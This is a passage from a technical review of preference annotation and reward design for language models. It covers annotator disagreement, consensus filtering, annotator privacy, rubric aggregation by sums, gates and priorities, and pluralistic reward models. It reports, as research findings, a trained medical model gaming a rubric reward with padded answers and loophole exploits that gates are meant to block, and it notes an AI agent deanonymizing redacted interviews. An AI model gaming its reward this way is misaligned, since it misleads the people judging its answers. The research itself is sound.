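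Another method is to start with a few annotators and add more if they disagree. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues started with three and added two when needed. They averaged 3.41 annotators per sample, so about a fifth of the samples got the extra two. This saves money but misses some real splits. If a population divides evenly between A and B, the first three annotators will all choose the same message a quarter of the time, and no more will be added. It is safer to give a random sample of items the full number of annotators, then add annotators to contested items outside that sample. The dataset should record why each item got the number of annotators it did, since a collection of contested items would make people look more divided than they are.

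### What a consensus filter removes

Developers often remove answers that other annotators don't share. RLBFF, for example, used a language model to extract separate principles from the written feedback of up to three annotators per response. The model gave each principle a yes-or-no answer, such as "includes inline comments: no", and quoted the passage that supported it. Wang and colleagues dropped principles whose quotation didn't match the feedback (2.2%) and principles that the response only partly met (13.8%).

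Most of the fall from 1.2 million principles to about 100,000 came from requiring every other annotator to raise a similar principle. A second model scored how similar two principles were in meaning, so "accuracy" could match "correctness". Two principles matched if they scored above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Merging the matching principles from different annotators left 33,000.

The team chose precision over recall, accepting the loss of some valid principles to avoid keeping doubtful ones. It had plenty of principles to start with, thought a single annotator's view might not reflect the consensus, and wanted to avoid training on badly specified criteria.

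Test results support the 0.8 threshold. The reward model scored 76.3% on JudgeBench with that threshold, against 72.3% with a looser one of 0.7, which left 95,000 merged principles, and 73.7% with a stricter one of 0.9, which left 11,000. But JudgeBench mainly tests correctness, so these scores don't measure the filter's effect on matters of taste. The team also built a test that covers other qualities, such as clarity, but included only labels on which all three annotators agreed.

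The filter keeps only criteria that all three annotators mention, so it favors the ones most people think of. Suppose 70% of annotators comment on accuracy and 30% on tone, independently of one another. Before filtering, comments on accuracy are a little over twice as common as comments on tone. But all three annotators will mention accuracy for 34% of responses and tone for only 2.7%, so after filtering, accuracy is about 13 times as common. Some stylistic criteria do survive, and clarity was among the most common principles that remained, but a less obvious preference, such as a dislike of stiff greetings, is unlikely to survive.

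For message B, one annotator might write that it is too stiff, another that it is suitably respectful, and a third only that the date is right. The consensus filter would drop both comments on tone. If the date were wrong and only one annotator noticed, the filter would drop that comment too, although an adjudicator would have confirmed it. So requiring consensus is a poor way to clean comments on either kind of criterion.

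A developer can add a field that records whether each answer passed the filter, instead of deleting the ones that failed. The training team can still use only the consensus answers, and others can use the rest for different purposes.

Some training methods need a record of annotators' disagreements, which a dataset that keeps only the winning responses lacks. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) used agreement among MultiPref's four annotators to estimate how strongly people preferred one response to another. The resulting reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, than one trained in the usual way, and it matched the usual method's score with about 30% fewer pairs. The time annotators took to answer did not help.

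### Publishing individual answers

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail at which developers publish labels. For the tone of messages A and B, outsiders could learn the following from each:

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|
| One final label | More people chose A than B |
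| The label distribution | Four chose A, three chose B, two would send either and one had no opinion |
| Individual answers with pseudonyms | Whether the three who chose B prefer formal messages elsewhere too |
| Individual answers with background data | Whether people who have written to Japanese landlords choose B more often |

Anyone with the individual answers can calculate the label distribution or pick a winning label, but nobody can recover the answers from the winning label alone. If the developer deletes the answers after combining them, the loss is permanent, because a new panel would produce new answers from different people at a later date.

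The final labels can poorly reflect many annotators' views. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with the majority's on eight tasks. On the task of identifying disgust in a text, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, agreement was similarly low for about a third of nearly 1,500 annotators. Some of these people may have been careless, but checking this requires the individual labels. The team recommends publishing those labels, preferably anonymously, and letting users decide how to combine them.

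### Annotators' backgrounds and privacy

Data on annotators' backgrounds can show whether a panel resembles the people who will use the system, and whether a majority vote favors one group. On the positive-or-negative task, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, and Black annotators had 0.37. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group. The averages for men and women didn't differ significantly.

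*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) found that recent dataset papers reported annotators' backgrounds sparsely and inconsistently. Some uses don't require this information. For example, *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes models that learn individual annotators' tendencies from pseudonyms and labels alone.

Removing names doesn't make people anonymous. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites a well-known finding that postcode, date of birth and gender are together enough to single out 87% of the US population. Free text can also identify people. The researchers gave an AI agent with web search partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be correct, though they couldn't fully verify them. In their experiments,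 the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

A persistent pseudonym makes an annotator's answers useful, but it also makes her easier to identify because it links hundreds of her one-sentence reasons. Although each reason reveals much less than an interview, P08 might mention her years in Osaka in one, her work as a nurse in another and her twins in a third.

Other fields have developed some safeguards. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024) describes a public dataset that groups contributors' ages into ten-year bands. If fewer than ten people share a combination of potentially identifying details, its builders hide those details or merge the group into a larger one. The license also prohibits users from trying to identify anyone. A check before release can find people whom these rules miss. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) reports that two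 of the 3,662 participants in eight datasets were potentially identifiable.

A rule of ten is hard to satisfy with a typical annotation panel. Six age bands, three gender categories and ten countries make 180 combinations, so a panel of 200 people would average about one person in each, and the developer would have to hide almost everything. It is better to publish only one or two fields that matter for the criterion, such as whether the annotator has ever written to a Japanese landlord.

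Publishing too much is as hard to reverse as deleting too much, because other people will already have copies. A sensible compromise is to keep the full record and divide it into files with different access:

| File | Contents | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Individual answers, pseudonyms, instructions, adjudication decisions | Public |
| Background | One or two broad fields, with small groups merged | Public after a privacy check, with annotators' consent |
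| Reasons | Annotators' written explanations | Researchers who agree not to identify anyone |
| Key | The link between pseudonyms and real accounts | A few named staff |

The pseudonyms should be random and specific to one dataset, so that nobody can link P08's answers across projects. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about how similar faces look, replaced the annotators' account numbers on a crowdsourcing site with random identifiers and published background data with the annotators' consent.

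Deleting the key would protect annotators further, but they could then no longer withdraw their answers. In one example from *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting annotation, the builders deliberately kept no link between annotators and their answers, so they told annotators in advance that withdrawal would be impossible. A developer can instead keep the key until a stated deadline, remove the answers of anyone who withdraws by then, and then publish the dataset.

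## Turning separate labels into a training signal

Training usually needs one score for each response, even if a dataset labels the date, the length and the tone separately. The developer therefore has to combine the labels, and the obvious methods fail in different cases.

### Weighted sums

The most common method adds up the criteria. Shan and Shao write the reward as

reward = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + … + wK × sK

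where each s is the response's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. The formula is easy to read and adjust, but a response can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others.

Suppose a rubric for the message to the landlord has six equally weighted criteria: the right date, the word limit and four courtesies, such as a polite closing. Message A gets the date and length right but includes only one courtesy, so it scores 3 out of 6. Message C has the wrong date and is too long, but it includes all four courtesies and scores 4. Training on these scores would favor messages like C.

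*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar result in medical models. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a weighted sum of an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward, then measured two scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. "Coverage" was the score on detailed criteria written for each question, much like those used in training. "Appropriateness" was the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that weren't used in training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in the text.

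The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Replacing an answer's key advice with a medical term could therefore raise its reward.

An LLM judge scored both measures, so the exact figures depend on its standards. But two LLM judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In creative and practical writing, however, the same kind of reward raised appropriateness by 16 points.

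Changing the weights did not help in the medical experiment, where appropriateness ended at 25.3. In principle, a large enough weight does solve the landlord problem. If the date counts for more than all the other criteria together, no number of courtesies can make up for a wrong date. This gives the date strict priority, which has its own difficulties.

### Gates

With a gate, a response that fails a required criterion gets nothing, however good it is otherwise. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use this formula:

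reward = (share of rubric criteria met) × g1 × g2 × … × gM

Each gate g is 1 if the response passes a required criterion and 0 if it fails. The gates are meant to prevent reward hacking. During training, an LLM judge compares the highest-scoring response with a good reference answer. If the response has exploited a loophole, the judge can add a criterion that prohibits the trick, and any response that violates it scores zero.

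In the landlord example, the developer can use the date and the word limit as gates, then reward responses that pass both according to their tone score. C fails and gets zero. A and B pass, so their rewards depend only on tone.

Multiplying works only if the tone score can't fall below 0, and Bradley-Terry scores have no minimum. If a reward model gives A a tone score of −14.5, multiplying by 1 leaves it at −14.5, while C's score multiplied by 0 is 0, so C ranks above A. The developer should first convert the tone score to a number between 0 and 1, such as the predicted share of people who would prefer the message to a fixed reference message.

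Gates also make it harder to learn from failure. A popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. As *VeriGate* (2026) points out, when every response in the group gets the same reward, the reward gives the algorithm nothing to work with. If each response passes the gate with probability p, all eight in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸:

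| Chance that a response passes | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 5% | 66% |

Several gates can bring a system down this table quickly. Three independent gates, each with a 50% pass rate, leave only 12.5% of responses.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends a smooth gate for this reason. It multiplies the reward for good behavior by f × σ(f), where f measures correctness and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model. The multiplier is 0 when f is 0, about 0.31 when f is 0.5 and about 0.73 when f is 1. A partly correct answer therefore gets some of the reward for good behavior, but a completely wrong one gets none. The smoothing makes no difference for a moving date, which is either right or wrong, and it can't help if nearly every response is completely wrong.

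Judge errors are another problem. If an LLM judge wrongly fails 5% of good responses on each of ten independent gates, about 40% of flawless responses score zero. A gate also penalizes a message one word over an 80-word limit as harshly as one with the wrong date. Developers should therefore use gates only for failures that make a response unusable and that they can check reliably, and give partial credit elsewhere.

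The medical experiment gives some support for scoring criteria together. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them, and crediting a group only if the response met all of its criteria, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, which also rewrote each group and added conditions under which it failed, reached 36.8. But giving partial credit within each group did about as well (36.3), as did asking the judge for one score for the whole list (36.7), so the all-or-nothing rule wasn't essential. Putting all the criteria in a single all-or-nothing group gave 36.9, but coverage was lower, and in about two-thirds of the sampled groups of responses, every response got the same reward. All these versions scored far below the untrained model's 54.1.

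### Strict dominance

Strict dominance, or lexicographic ordering, ranks the criteria by priority. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) describes preferences in which a lower priority matters only to someone who is indifferent on all the higher ones. For the landlord, the developer would compare messages first on the date, then on length, then on tone. C loses to A and B on the date. A and B tie on date and length, so tone decides between them.

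Strict dominance has an advantage over a gate when every message has the wrong date. The gate gives them all zero, but strict dominance still ranks the ones that keep to the word limit above the others.

The weakness is that tone matters only after an exact tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that under a lexicographic objective, a tiny gain on the first priority outweighs a large gain on the second. If the first criterion is an accuracy score from 0 to 1, a message scoring 0.91 beats one scoring 0.90 even if everyone prefers the second message's tone, and the 0.01 difference may be noise in the judge's score. Exact ties are rare on such a fine scale, so the tone labels would hardly affect training.

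Treating small differences as ties can make the ranking circular, so that no single score can represent it. Suppose the developer ignores accuracy differences below 0.05, and three messages score 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 on accuracy. The first and second tie on accuracy, and the first wins on tone. The second and third also tie on accuracy, and the second wins on tone. But the third beats the first on accuracy. Pass-or-fail criteria avoid this problem, as do fixed bands, although two nearly identical scores can then fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

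Strict priorities are also easy to get wrong in a formula. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system for generating scientific ideas that uses nine yes-or-no criteria, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all criteria it meets, which should encourage progress early in training. But according to the published formula, an idea that meets all five primary criteria gets 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria gets 7. Giving 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary criterion would keep the intended order.

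### When the rubric doesn't determine a winner

If a developer uses none of these rules and asks an LLM judge for an overall winner, the judge still has to combine the criteria somehow. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a rubric supports any winner at all.

In one of their examples, a user asks how to get to campus. One response names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. The first response meets the first two of the rubric's four criteria, and the second meets the last two. If the first two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, it loses by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner.

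The general test uses the difference between the two responses on each criterion, x1 to xK:

gap = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wK × xK

The developer finds the smallest and largest gaps that any permitted set of weights can produce. If both are above zero, the first response wins, and if both are below zero, the second wins. Otherwise, the developer has to add a rule or leave the pair undecided. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes and strict priorities need separate treatment, so a developer with a gate on the date would apply it before this test.

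To test whether LLM judges stay within the limits of a rubric, the team built 4,200 pairs of responses to simple tasks such as arithmetic. Each pair had exact results for five criteria, including correctness and concision. The instructions allowed the judge to pick a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. They also barred it from inventing weights or counting which response won more criteria. In 1,345 pairs, each response was better on at least one criterion, so the correct answer was that the rubric didn't determine a winner.

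Six open models with reasoning turned off handled all the other pairs correctly, but they picked unsupported winners on 9% to 81% of these conflicts. The team also swapped the order of the responses. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same response in both orders, it chose the one that won more criteria, even though the instructions had prohibited deciding that way.

Reasoning models followed the rule much better. In a related test that covered every possible pattern of results, three of them broke it only twice in 9,720 judgments. But the developer still has to state the rule. When GPT-6.1-sol read the actual responses without instructions on trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgments of conflicting pairs, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. With the explicit rule, it named no winners in the same 400.

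Criterion scores can also conflict with a person's overall preference when they come from other annotators. In MultiPref, people compared responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference. When Pan and colleagues applied their strict rule to each person's own criterion scores, the result disagreed with that person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When they used the average of the other three annotators' scores instead, disagreement rose to 780 cases (28.8%). It rose by a similar amount when they used a single other annotator's scores, so averaging wasn't the cause.

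The 0.6% figure probably looks better than it should, because annotators tend to score the response they prefer higher on every criterion, but the result is still a reason not to average criterion scores before combining them. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from truthfulness and how much from the other two criteria. For a convergent criterion, an adjudicated label should replace an annotator's mistake, even if her overall preference then looks inconsistent. For a variable criterion, another annotator's score shouldn't replace hers, because the two annotators are answering different questions.

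Stating a trade-off between criteria lets the developer decide more pairs, but the added decisions are less reliable. In the HUMAINE dataset, people judged chatbots on four criteria, including communication style and safety. The strict rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then allowed each criterion a weight between 0.20 and 0.40, so a response that wins three criteria always beats one that wins the fourth, since even the least favorable weights give 0.60 to 0.40. This raised the share of comparisons decided to 80.5%, but decisions on the new pairs contradicted the person's overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for pairs the strict rule had already decided. The new pairs are therefore good candidates for paid human review.

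### From a split vote to a score

Suppose that 20 people have compared the tone of A and B, and C is out of the running. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the share who prefer A into a gap between the two scores:

rA − rB = ln(share preferring A/share preferring B)

If the vote is 10 to 10, the gap is ln(1) = 0, and the tone score gives training no reason to favor either message. But the panel may consist of two groups of ten, perhaps people with and without experience of Japanese business letters:

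| Voters | Prefer A | Prefer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 9 | 1 | ln 9 = +2.2 |
| Second group | 1 | 9 | −ln 9 = −2.2 |
| Everyone | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The choice matters to nearly everyone on the panel, but a gap of 0 hides this. Training on the individual votes without the groups doesn't solve the problem, because a single score for each message can't be both 2.2 points higher and 2.2 points lower.

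A majority label loses more information because it doesn't record the vote margin. If the vote is 12 to 8, the true gap is ln(12/8), or about 0.4, but the label is the same as for a vote of 20 to 0. For a single pair, the training loss keeps falling as the model's predicted gap grows, so only other data or a limit on training stops the model from becoming ever more certain.

If 60% of people prefer friendly messages and a new panel of 20 votes on each of many pairs, the friendly message wins the majority in about 86% of the pairs that don't tie. A model trained on those majorities learns a gap of about 1.8 instead of 0.4. If the same 20 people judge every pair and always vote 12 to 8 for the friendly message, every majority label favors the friendly message.

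Even an accurate gap doesn't guarantee varied output. Much depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the mathematical optimum, the odds of writing A rather than B are

new odds = old odds × exp((rA − rB)/β)

If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the reward gap is 0.4, training with β = 1 produces a system that writes A 60% of the time, which matches the 12–8 vote. With β = 0.1, it writes A about 98% of the time. A developer can therefore preserve the 12–8 split in the dataset and the reward model and still end up with a system that is almost always friendly.

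### Reward models that keep the variation

Zhang and colleagues, whose work on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 traced the causes of disagreement, also built a reward model that predicts how much people will differ. It gives each response an average score μ and a standard deviation σ. The gap between two responses then follows a normal distribution with

average = μA − μB

variance = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

The correlation ρ accounts for the fact that someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, the team estimates ρ from the share of annotators who called a tie. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The same bands apply to B on the negative side. Training brings the predicted share of each answer as close as possible to the annotators' actual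 shares.

Two pairs of responses can both have an average gap of 0 but differ in how much people disagree about them. If the gap's standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If it is 2, only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. Bradley-Terry would give both pairs a gap of 0.

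On MultiPref, the new model picked the preferred response about as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at recognizing divided pairs, with an AUROC of 0.615 against 0.458. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher "divided" score than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree, so guessing gives 0.5. At 0.615, the new model still got nearly four in ten of these comparisons wrong. On HelpSteer2, the AUROC was 0.582 for the new model and 0.482 for the Bradley-Terry model.

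The variance can't distinguish a difference in taste from a factual error that half the annotators missed, which is a reason to train such a model on the tone answers alone. It also shows that people differ but not who prefers what. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divided pairs or handling them specially during training. Removing them would bring back the consensus filter, so special handling makes more sense for tone.

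In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler change to ordinary reward models. They required a larger margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses when people agreed more. The margin was 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for 12 to 8 and 0 for 10 to 10. On 106 examples with several valid answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and estimated public preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626.

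The evidence is modest because the training votes came from a language model and three people estimated the public's preferences. The method also leaves the standard training formula unchanged when the margin is 0, so training still pushes the scores of an evenly split pair apart if the dataset names a winner.

Another approach uses several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of weighted reward models "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of the total weight on models that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. If 12 of 20 people prefer A, a model with a weight of 0.6 could score A higher and another with a weight of 0.4 could score B higher. The error for a pair is the squared difference between the two shares, which is 0 in this example. A single model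 that scores A higher would have an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

The team proved that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average error the developer will accept. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so they built a set one model at a time, training each new model on what the previous ones got wrong. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, two to four small models had a lower error than any single model that always picks one side, and the improvement tapered off after about six.

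That comparison doesn't show that a set of models beats a good Bradley-Terry model, which can also predict 60%. The set's advantage is that each model in it has its own consistent ranking, so a developer could train a separate system on each.

The method doesn't require a record of who cast each vote, so it suits datasets that publish only label distributions. But the models may not correspond to real groups of people. If half the panel prefers the formal message in each of two pairs, you can't tell from the shares whether it was the same half both times, but you could if each vote were linked to an annotator's pseudonym.

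### Reward models for particular groups

When the developer has good reason to expect differences between groups, it can train a reward model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven countries in the PRISM dataset, including Chile, Mexico and Israel. Because each country has little data, the method starts from a general reward model and uses it to choose what to train on.

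Their method first drops most of the pairs on which the general model already agrees with the country's annotator. It then gives less weight to pairs on which the two disagree strongly:

weight = exp((score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response)/β), up to a maximum of 1

Both scores come from the general model. With β = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.37 if the annotator's choice scores 1 point below the alternative, and 0.05 if it scores 3 points below.

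The results depended on the starting model. With an older model from the OpenAssistant project, average accuracy on the countries' preferences was 58.6% before training, 62.1% after ordinary training on all of a country's data, and 63.4% with the tuned method. With the newer Tülu 3 model, accuracy was 62.9% after ordinary training, 61.8% with the full method even after tuning, and 63.0% with weighting alone.

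Oh and colleagues also compared the OpenAssistant-based models with survey answers from four countries. Average similarity rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, but they had chosen countries where the method had already done well on PRISM, and the score for Australia fell slightly.

The weighting is meant to keep a country's model from learning extreme views or annotators' errors. But it can suppress what the developer wants to learn when the criterion is variable. Suppose the general model strongly prefers friendly messages, and people who write to Japanese landlords strongly prefer formal ones. These writers' choices would get the smallest weights because they differ so much from the general model's. Checking the labels for errors first would be safer than treating a large disagreement as a likely error.

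Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they used only English data. A model trained on Mexicans' ratings of English conversations may not suit people writing in Spanish.

### When LLM judges disagree

Rubric rewards often come from a single LLM judge, and the choice of judge affects how well the trained model performs. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench.

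Averaging two judges didn't improve on the better one. A model trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge scored 0.296 and one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.338, while training with their average gave 0.307. Ignoring responses on which the two judges' ratings were more than 30% of the scale apart raised the score to 0.347. To do this, the team replaced the reward for each such response with the average reward of the rest of its group, so GRPO neither encouraged nor discouraged it. A model trained with another pair of judges, using the same filter and giving more weight to the more confident judge, scored 0.364.

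These gains may not be robust. The team tried four thresholds on a sample of the HealthBench questions, and only one did better than no filter. The published intervals come from resampling the test results, so they don't cover differences between training runs. For GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the team trained each version five times. The best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which isn't a significant difference.

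Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could remove a response because only one judge detected a safety problem. When judges disagree on a convergent criterion such as safety, the response should go to a stronger judge or a person. Two judges may also disagree on tone because they have learned different styles, and removing the response leaves the system with only the styles that both accept.

### What the trained system could do

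Even when a reward preserves different views, the developer has to choose how the system should use them. Oh et al. and Halpern et al. both draw on three established forms of pluralistic output. An *Overton* system presents a range of reasonable answers, a *steerable* one adapts to a particular user or group, and a *distributional* one varies its answers to match the spread of views in a population over many requests. The developer can also pick one style for everyone.

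Suppose 60% of users want a friendly message to the landlord and 40% want a formal one:

| Approach | What users get | Share who get their preferred style |
|---|---|---|
| One style | Always friendly | 60% |
| Distributional | Friendly 60% of the time, formal 40%, at random | 52% |
| Steerable, guessing right 80% of the time | Whichever style the system thinks they want | 80% |
| Overton | Both messages, with a note on the difference | 100%, but they have to read both |

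The distributional system satisfies 52% of users (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for the system that is always friendly, because many users get the wrong style by chance. It suits stories or images better, since users benefit from variety there. In this example, adapting to the user is better than using a single style only if the system guesses the user's preference correctly more than 60% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that models told to imitate a viewpoint often produce stereotypes, and that extreme personalization can create echo chambers.

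For the landlord, it would be sensible to ask how well the user knows him, or to offer both messages if the user doesn't say. But the developer has to make sure the reward doesn't discourage this. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge score responses to ambiguous requests out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, compared with 6.94 for those that asked for clarification. A system trained with that judge would learn to ask less often.

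Whichever approach the developer chooses, the gate stays the same for every user. Both messages have to give the date as 31 March, and a user who prefers formal letters shouldn't get a less accurate one.

### Evidence from trained systems

Only some of these methods have evidence from systems that researchers trained with the resulting reward:

| Method | Where researchers tested it | Main uncertainty |
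|---|---|---|
| Making criteria hold together, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Trained systems | Appropriateness stayed below the untrained model's, and LLM judges did the scoring |
| Gates against loopholes, by Li and colleagues | Trained systems | The gates block exploits and don't separate facts from tone |
| Ignoring responses that divide judges, by Liu and colleagues | Trained systems | The medical gain depends on the threshold, and the science gain isn't significant |
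| Predicting an average and a variance, by Zhang and colleagues | Reward models | Nobody knows how best to use the variance in training |
| Margins based on agreement, by Padmakumar and colleagues | Reward models | The votes were synthetic and the test was small |
| Calibrated sets of models, by Halpern and colleagues | Reward models | The models ranked existing responses differently, but the team didn't train a system on each |
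| Country-specific models, by Oh and colleagues | Reward models | Results varied with the starting model |

All the results from trained systems concern the quality of answers. The evidence for preserving differences in taste comes from reward models, and the calculation with β shows that a system can lose variation its reward model has kept.

None of these studies compared a system trained on separate convergent and variable labels with one trained on overall preferences. A developer could make this comparison by having the same annotators judge the same responses in both ways. One system would learn from their overall preferences, and the other from a gate on the convergent labels and group-specific scores for tone. New users with known preferences would then rate both systems' messages for tone, while a program checked the dates. Both systems should start from the same model and stay about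 equally close to it, because otherwise a difference in variety could come from β instead of the labels.
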